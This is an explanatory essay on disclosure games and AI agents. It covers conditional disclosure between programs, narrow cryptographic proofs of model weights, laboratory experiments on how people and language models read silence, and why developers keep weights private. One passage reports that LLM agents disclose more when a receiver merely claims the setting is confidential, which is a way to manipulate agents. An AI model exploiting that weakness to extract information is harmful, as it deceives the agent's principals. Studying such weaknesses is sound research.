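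### Disclosure on agreed terms

In the remaining alternative, the holder reveals everything, but only to a party that has bound itself to agreed terms. DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example shows why the terms matter. One country offers to split some territory with another. If the second country refuses, they fight, both suffer losses, and the winner gets all the territory. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army or a weak one. The first country can also launch a sneak attack on the second's weak point, whether or not there is a war.

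To put numbers on this, let the territory be worth 1 and the war cost each side 0.1. The second country wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so fighting is worth 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. Suppose the first country thinks there is a 20% chance that its opponent is strong. If it offers 0.6, the second country accepts whatever its strength, and the first keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country accepts and a strong one fights, and the first country gets

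0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

on average. It therefore offers 0.2, and if the other country is strong, there is a war that wastes 0.2 in total.

The strong country could let in inspectors, but they would see its weak point as well as its army. Suppose that if a sneak attack succeeds, the attacker gains 0.1 and the victim loses 0.3, and that if it hits the wrong place, the attacker loses 0.2. With two equally likely places, an attacker who guesses loses 0.05 on average, so the opponent attacks only if inspectors report the weak point. If they do, the strong country gets a better offer, 0.6, but loses 0.3 to the attack, leaving it with half of what it would get from war. So it keeps the inspectors out, and its opponent can't tell its silence from a weak country's.

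Now suppose each side hands its decisions to a program that can read the other side's program. They agree on a deal in which a strong country gets 0.7 and a weak one 0.2, with no sneak attack. The second country's program reveals the country's army and weak point only if the first country's program is the one that carries out this deal. Otherwise, the second country reveals nothing and fights.

| | Strong country gets | Its opponent gets |
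|---|---|---|
| No inspection, so war | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Inspection without conditions | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Inspection on agreed terms | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The first country's average across both kinds of opponent rises from 0.68 to 0.70, so it gains too. A weak country still gets 0.2. It would prefer to pass for a strong one and get 0.7, but these terms require it to show its army.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem, the traditional name for a theorem showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. With conditional disclosure, the outcomes that can occur in equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least its guaranteed minimum. This minimum is what a player that knows its own private information could still get if all the others tried to punish it and withheld their own information. The equilibrium outcomes include every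 efficient outcome that meets these minimums, where an outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse.

The proof follows the example. Each player submits a program that reveals the player's private information to players with the agreed program and then plays the player's part in the agreed outcome. If one player submits something else, the others share their information with each other but not with that player, and they punish the deviator. The deviator can't get more than its minimum payoff, and the agreed outcome gives it at least that much, so it has no reason to deviate.

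Players can sustain more outcomes with programs that reveal their owners' types conditionally than with programs that can't prove those types or that reveal them unconditionally. Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players that can bind themselves but can't prove anything. Her result covers only outcomes in which nobody gains by lying about their type, so it excludes a deal that gives 0.7 for strength and 0.2 for weakness. In a 2012 paper by Peters and Szentes, programs reveal their owners' types unconditionally. A player that has to punish a cheat has then already revealed its type to the cheat, which can exploit that information, so the players can again sustain fewer outcomes.

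The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Each player must be able to prove its private information, read the others' programs before revealing anything, and commit to its own. All players must start from the same probabilities and, if the agreed outcome involves chance, trust the same random signal. They must also settle on one of the many outcomes the theorem allows, and it provides no method for choosing. The simplest version recognises only exact copies of the agreed program, so two programs that would behave identically but differ by one character would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also construct programs that can cooperate with others written differently, but the result is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player might gain a very small amount by switching programs.

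Binding commitment is probably the hardest of these assumptions for AI agents to meet. An opponent can't unlearn where a weak point is, so its promise not to attack has to last as long as the weak point does. Likewise, a receiver with a copy of an agent's weights has to be prevented from reselling them long after the negotiation ends, and a program that controls only that negotiation doesn't ensure this.

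A narrow proof requires no such promise. If the strong country could prove only its strength, its opponent would learn nothing it could use in an attack. Human inspectors can hardly assess an army without seeing how it is deployed, but a sealed machine can examine a whole file and report only one fact about it. Agents may therefore be able to avoid the country's difficulty.

Proof of strength wouldn't quite be enough by itself. The opponent would raise its offer to 0.6, which would leave the strong country no better off than a war would, so the country would have little reason to give the proof. It needs the opponent to agree to a better split beforehand. With a narrow proof and a binding split, the strong country gets 0.7 without revealing its weak point to anyone, and each side has to enforce only a division of territory that both can see.

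### What silence means once narrow proofs are cheap

Most of the harms that might excuse a holder from publishing its weights come from other people having a copy. A narrow proof doesn't give anyone a copy, so the holder can't cite those harms to refuse a receiver's request for one. As such proofs become easier to produce, refusing to give one becomes stronger evidence that the holder is hiding something bad, and refusing to publish the weights becomes weaker evidence of it.

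The fixed-cost example shows both changes. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing the weights costs 0.4. A narrow proof shows an agent's exact quality.

| Cost of a narrow proof | Agents whose holders prove their quality | Average worth of an agent with no proof of any kind | Average worth of an agent with unpublished weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such proof exists | Above 0.8, by publishing | 0.4 | 0.4 |
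| 0.2 | Above 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | Above 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | Above 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Once the narrow proof exists, nobody publishes, so a receiver can't infer anything about an agent's quality from the fact that its weights are private. Knowing only that, the receiver values the agent at 0.5, the average for all agents. But if the agent's holder won't prove anything, that value falls towards zero. A receiver that kept treating unpublished weights as a bad sign would turn away every agent on the market, including those with excellent proofs.

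Proofs that take little compute also weaken the excuse that a sender doesn't have the weights. A firm that rents its agent's model can't publish them, but the provider could commit to the model once and attach proofs to the replies it sends for all its customers. Constantin lists customers of routing services, which pass requests on to other companies' models, among those who could use FlashProve to check what they are getting. If providers routinely offered such proofs, a firm with a rented model could answer a receiver's question about its agent as well as a developer could.

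Some holders would still refuse for innocent reasons. Unraveling forces senders to disclose a fact only if some of them gain by proving it. A country asked where its weak point is will refuse wherever it is, so a receiver learns nothing about the location from the refusal. The same is true of a buyer asked for the highest price it would pay. Published weights might expose such secrets along with the agent's honesty, so a holder could reasonably keep all of it private. With a narrower proof, the holder can show that its agent keeps promises without revealing its price limit. A receiver should then draw a conclusion only if the holder is silent about the promises.

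Publishing the weights can still be cheaper than a narrower proof. If every receiver wants its own tests, the agent pays for each one, but it publishes only once. If publishing costs 10 in total and a narrow proof costs 0.01 per deal, publishing is cheaper for an agent that expects more than 1,000 deals. The threshold would be much lower for an agent built by retraining a public model, because it has little to hide.

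Distrust of sealed hardware or new cryptography is a weaker reason to demand weights than it seems. The receiver would still have to check that the published weights were the ones running, and the strongest methods for that use the same hardware and the same kind of cryptography. Having a copy of the weights also allows simpler checks, but these often miss a single altered reply, which is what a receiver in a negotiation has most reason to fear.

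For now, few holders can give a cryptographic proof. FlashProve is a recent prototype, tested on a single model. In Dye's model, when few holders can give a proof, an agent without one is worth nearly as much as an ordinary agent. Its value falls towards zero only once almost every holder can give a proof.

Even an honest holder with the right software may sometimes fail to give a proof. *FlashProve-Next* notes that the model a company actually runs can drift away from the whole-number version in the proof, leaving the company unable to prove a genuine reply. If this happened to one holder in a hundred, a tenth of all holders would give no proof. *FlashProve-Next* sets a target of at most one honest failure in about a million replies. If holders were unable to give a proof that rarely, only one in a thousand would stay silent, and a silent agent would be worth 0.001.

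## Do receivers in fact treat silence as bad news?

The last assumption of the unraveling argument is that receivers believe the worst about a silent sender and that senders expect this. Economists can test it with a laboratory game in which disclosure is free and truthful and everyone knows that every sender can disclose. If senders still hide good news, either they or the receivers aren't reasoning as the argument assumes.

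### Laboratory experiments

The best-known test is *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). A sender gets a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is. The sender earns more the higher the guess is, whatever the number. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 shows it, and receivers take silence to mean 1.

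Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. How much they hid depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers guessed too high when a sender was silent. This happened when receivers had no repeated feedback and so couldn't learn from round to round what silent senders had been hiding.

*Naivety about hidden information* (Montero and Sheth, 2019) repeated the version without feedback with 303 participants in Nottingham, who each played 30 rounds. Each sender faced two receivers. Montero and Sheth also tried two ways of helping the receivers. In one variant, the two receivers could chat for up to a minute before guessing. In the other, the number represented a restaurant's hygiene rating, which restaurants in England can choose whether to display.

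| | Standard version | Receivers could chat | Hygiene ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who showed it | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Senders with a 2 who showed it | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Senders with a 3 who showed it | 63% | 69% | 63% |
| Senders with a 4 who showed it | 84% | 84% | 93% |
| Senders with a 5 who showed it | 90% | 87% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Receivers' average guess about a hidden number | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

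In the standard version, senders with a number above 1 hid it 38% of the time. Receivers did treat silence as bad news, since their average guess of 2.26 was well below 3, the average of all the numbers, but their guesses were still too high on average. Their average guess is what we would see if about 29% of receivers assumed a silent sender was average and the rest guessed correctly. Neither the chat nor the familiar setting changed the guesses significantly. A VoxEU column on the earlier experiment urged policymakers to help customers understand what silence means, and these results are discouraging for that advice.

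Receivers would have done worse if they had followed the theory exactly. Guessing 1 every time would have been too low by 0.96 on average, while their actual guesses were too high by 0.30. Extreme scepticism is correct only if senders expect it and respond to it, which these senders did not do.

Some senders misjudged their own interests too. A sender with a 2 could expect a slightly higher guess by hiding it, so silence made some sense. A sender with a 3 could expect a guess of only about 2.3 by hiding it, yet more than a third of them hid it. Senders who thought that receivers would guess below the true number were 10 percentage points more likely to show it, other things being equal.

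Senders with middling numbers have the hardest reasoning to do. A sender with a 5 can see at once that showing it can't hurt, but one with a 2 has to work out that senders with a 5, a 4 or a 3 will show theirs, and that receivers will have worked this out too. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann found in an earlier experiment that players who needed more of these steps were less likely to reveal.

Players in another experiment came much closer to the theory. In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games*, Li and Schipper (2020) had 372 participants at a Californian university play a game with four quality levels. Sellers could make any true statement about quality, such as "3 or 4", and buyers then chose how many units to buy. Among participants who played this game for all 30 rounds, 76% of outcomes matched the theory exactly, meaning that the true quality was the lowest one the seller's statement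 allowed and the buyer bought accordingly. Random play would have produced 12%.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Li and Schipper's participants kept switching between buyer and seller, so each had experience of the other side's decision. They also saw their earnings after every round, which let buyers work out what the quality had been. Feedback may not be the whole explanation, because Li and Schipper found only weak evidence that players learned over the rounds.

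The experiments without feedback are probably the better guide for weights, because a receiver that deals with a silent agent may find out whether the agent kept a particular promise, but rarely finds out what its weights would have shown. Receivers may also prefer not to think the worst. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet found that people were significantly less sceptical about silence when the sceptical conclusion reflected badly on themselves. A manager who has already chosen an agent and recommended it to colleagues might be less sceptical about its silence for the same reason.

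### Outside the laboratory

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of food labels in which makers of healthier products chose to print nutritional information and makers of less healthy ones often didn't. When labels became compulsory, bad features became visible and demand shifted. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every product without a label, a compulsory label could only have improved their opinion of it. The shift therefore suggests that shoppers had been too trusting of unlabeled products, although a label that is easier to notice could also change what people buy.

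Erlei and colleagues' own experiment is closer to the problem of choosing an AI agent. Participants could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. When participants knew nothing about individual systems, they used AI too little if few systems were bad and too much if many were. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The experimenters decided what to disclose, so participants had no reason to treat missing information as a sign of quality. But a receiver has to estimate the quality of unknown agents before it can adjust that estimate for silence, and these participants found it difficult to make the initial estimate.

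### What trusting receivers do to the four agents

Suppose that a fraction *n* of receivers are trusting and value a silent agent at 1.5, the average of all four, while the rest value it at 0. A silent holder then gets 1.5*n* on average. The holder of agent 1 can get 1 by publishing, so it stays silent if

1.5*n* > 1, or *n* > 2/3

The holders of agents 2 and 3 publish however many receivers are trusting, because silence never brings them more than 1.5.

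Once the holder of agent 1 is silent, the sceptical receivers are also wrong. Silent agents are now worth 0.5 on average, and a sceptic that still pays 0 will lose them to other buyers. If the sceptics adjust and pay 0.5, a silent holder gets

1.5*n* + 0.5(1 − *n*) = 0.5 + *n*

which is more than 1 whenever *n* is above one half. By correcting their estimate, the sceptics have made silence more attractive. When between half and two thirds of receivers are trusting, there are two stable outcomes. If the sceptics expect the holder of agent 1 to publish, they pay 0 for silence and it publishes. If they expect it to hide, they pay 0.5 and it hides.

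The 29% from the Nottingham experiment is below both thresholds, so that many trusting receivers would not be enough to keep agent 1's holder silent. When qualities lie closer together, however, even a few trusting receivers make a difference. Let quality be spread evenly from 0 to 1 again, and let the trusting receivers pay 0.5 for a silent agent while the others pay what it is really worth on average. If holders of agents below *t* stay silent, those agents are worth *t*/2, so

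*t* = 0.5*n* + (1 − *n*)*t*/2, which gives *t* = *n*/(1 + *n*)

If a tenth of receivers are trusting, 9% of holders stay silent. That share rises to 22% if 29% of receivers are trusting, and to a third if half are. The effect is milder than in Dye's model, where if a tenth of agents can't publish, 32% stay silent, including that tenth.

A careful receiver should also draw different conclusions in the two cases. If senders may be unable to publish, some silent agents are excellent, but if the only problem is that other receivers are trusting, every silent agent is worse than every published one. Even if all receivers were trusting, the silent agents would be the bottom half, worth 0.25 on average. Other receivers' trust explains why a holder might stay silent, but it gives a careful receiver no reason to think well of the agent.

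### Language models as receivers and senders

Many of the receivers that deal with AI agents will also be AI agents, and they may reason differently from students. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk to study how language models handle claims that they can only partly check. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and can state or omit each one. Up to half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver has a limited budget for checking them. The receiver then estimates all the facts, including those the sender omitted. Five models played both roles against one another.

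Mahmud and colleagues measured how badly a receiver thought of the missing facts, which they called pessimism:

pessimism = Σ *w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ), summed over the omitted facts

*μ*ᵢ is the average value of fact *i*, *g*ᵢ is the receiver's guess and *w*ᵢ is the fact's importance, with the *w*ᵢ adding up to 1. A receiver that fills every gap with the average scores zero, like the trusting receivers in the four-agent example. With 12 facts, the five models scored between 0.03 and 0.10. With 24 facts, senders omitted at least half of the information by importance, so receivers had much more to be suspicious about. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini scored between −0.02 and 0.

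This doesn't prove that the models were naive. MixTalk slightly penalizes senders for each fact they state, so an omitted fact may be a good one that wasn't worth stating. A perfect reasoner would not assume the worst, but it would probably guess somewhat below the average, since senders have more reason to state good facts than bad ones.

In another version of the game, closer to the unraveling argument, Mahmud and colleagues let a GPT-5 mini receiver see the truth about any fact that a Grok 4.1 Fast sender stated. The sender largely stopped inventing things and instead revealed only favourable facts. A receiver should be most suspicious of omissions in this version, because the sender could have proved anything good. But the receiver was less pessimistic than in a version where it could check nothing. It seems to have become more trusting in general as the sender's claims became more reliable,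 without accounting for the sender's switch from lying to leaving things out.

These were mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones have appeared since. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested some of them in a game where one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn three others, but can't prove that the warning is true. In the 79 games where the informed agent was honest, Claude Opus 5 voiced doubts about the warning 84% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 65% of the time. Across all models, 44% of the agents that voiced doubts entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. So newer models can be very suspicious, even to their own detriment, but here they were suspicious of another agent's statement rather than its silence. Neither experiment tests how a model values a sender that could have proved its quality for free but said nothing.

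Language models may be easier to make sceptical than people. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models judge criminal cases from the records of London's Old Bailey and told them to update their beliefs using particular formulas. Large models could do this from instructions alone, and small ones improved with training. The models eventually saw all the evidence, so they never had to interpret silence. But a principal could presumably also give its purchasing agent a formula that treats silence as bad news. If senders knew about the formula, they would expect the agent to respond to silence this way, as the unraveling argument requires.

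As senders, models disclose more or less depending partly on how safe disclosure appears. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), models had an average disclosure score of 0.30 when they had no information about confidentiality. A mere claim that the setting was confidential raised the score to 0.45, and evidence of a successful attestation raised it to 0.47. Evidence of a failed attestation cut it to 0.09. An agent that discloses little may therefore be reacting to a security warning rather than hiding something. Because a claim had nearly the same effect as evidence, a dishonest receiver could also get an agent to disclose more simply by promising confidentiality.

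### Who publishes weights in practice

In late 2026, the developers of the most capable models keep their weights private, and the best published weights belong to models some months behind. This is quite different from unraveling, which should start with the holders of the best agents.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January, up from three in its October 2025 estimate. The gap depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026, and that the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions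 and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones.

One possible explanation is that the holders of the best models lose the most by publishing, so the best agent can stay silent while a slightly worse one publishes. The behaviour of individual companies fits this. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed but has published the weights of a weaker one, GPT-OSS-120B. If it were trying to prove how good its models are, it would have published the best one first. Developers that trail the leaders have less to protect and may have more to gain from publishing, as Meta did with Llama.

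Developers' stated reasons for keeping weights private are weak evidence, because a company whose agent behaved badly could also cite competitors and criminals. Whether a company publishes its older models is more informative. Once open models have overtaken a closed one, its weights are of little use to competitors, and criminals can download a better model. A developer that still won't publish them needs another reason, such as legal risk, trade secrets that its newer models share, or something in the weights that it wants to hide.

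Another explanation is that capability is already visible without the weights. Epoch AI can rank closed and open models on the same index because anyone can pay to use a closed model and test it. If customers mainly want to know how capable a model is, its developer can satisfy them with test results and need not publish the weights. This is the strongest explanation for the order in which developers publish, since that order is about capability. Customers have not treated private weights as a sign of a weak model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put the annualised revenue of Anthropic, whose models are closed, at more than $65 billion. They attribute it to coding and agentic tasks, many of which they think the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do as well.

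Tests have their own weaknesses. The difference between public and secret benchmark scores could arise because some developers train their models on the public questions. If so, customers who rely on public scores will overrate those models. More importantly for a supply contract, a high score in coding is no evidence that an agent keeps its promises. Most receivers don't seem to ask for weights or any other proof that it does. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, for example, chose models mainly by how well they did the work. If nobody asks, a developer loses nothing by staying silent, and receivers can't infer anything from its silence about how its agent behaves.

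These explanations reinforce one another. If receivers paid nothing for a silent agent, the holder of agent 3 would stay silent only if publishing cost more than 3. If all receivers were trusting and paid 1.5, any cost above 1.5 would be enough. If test results had already persuaded them to pay the full 3, the holder would gain nothing by publishing, so any cost would keep the weights private.
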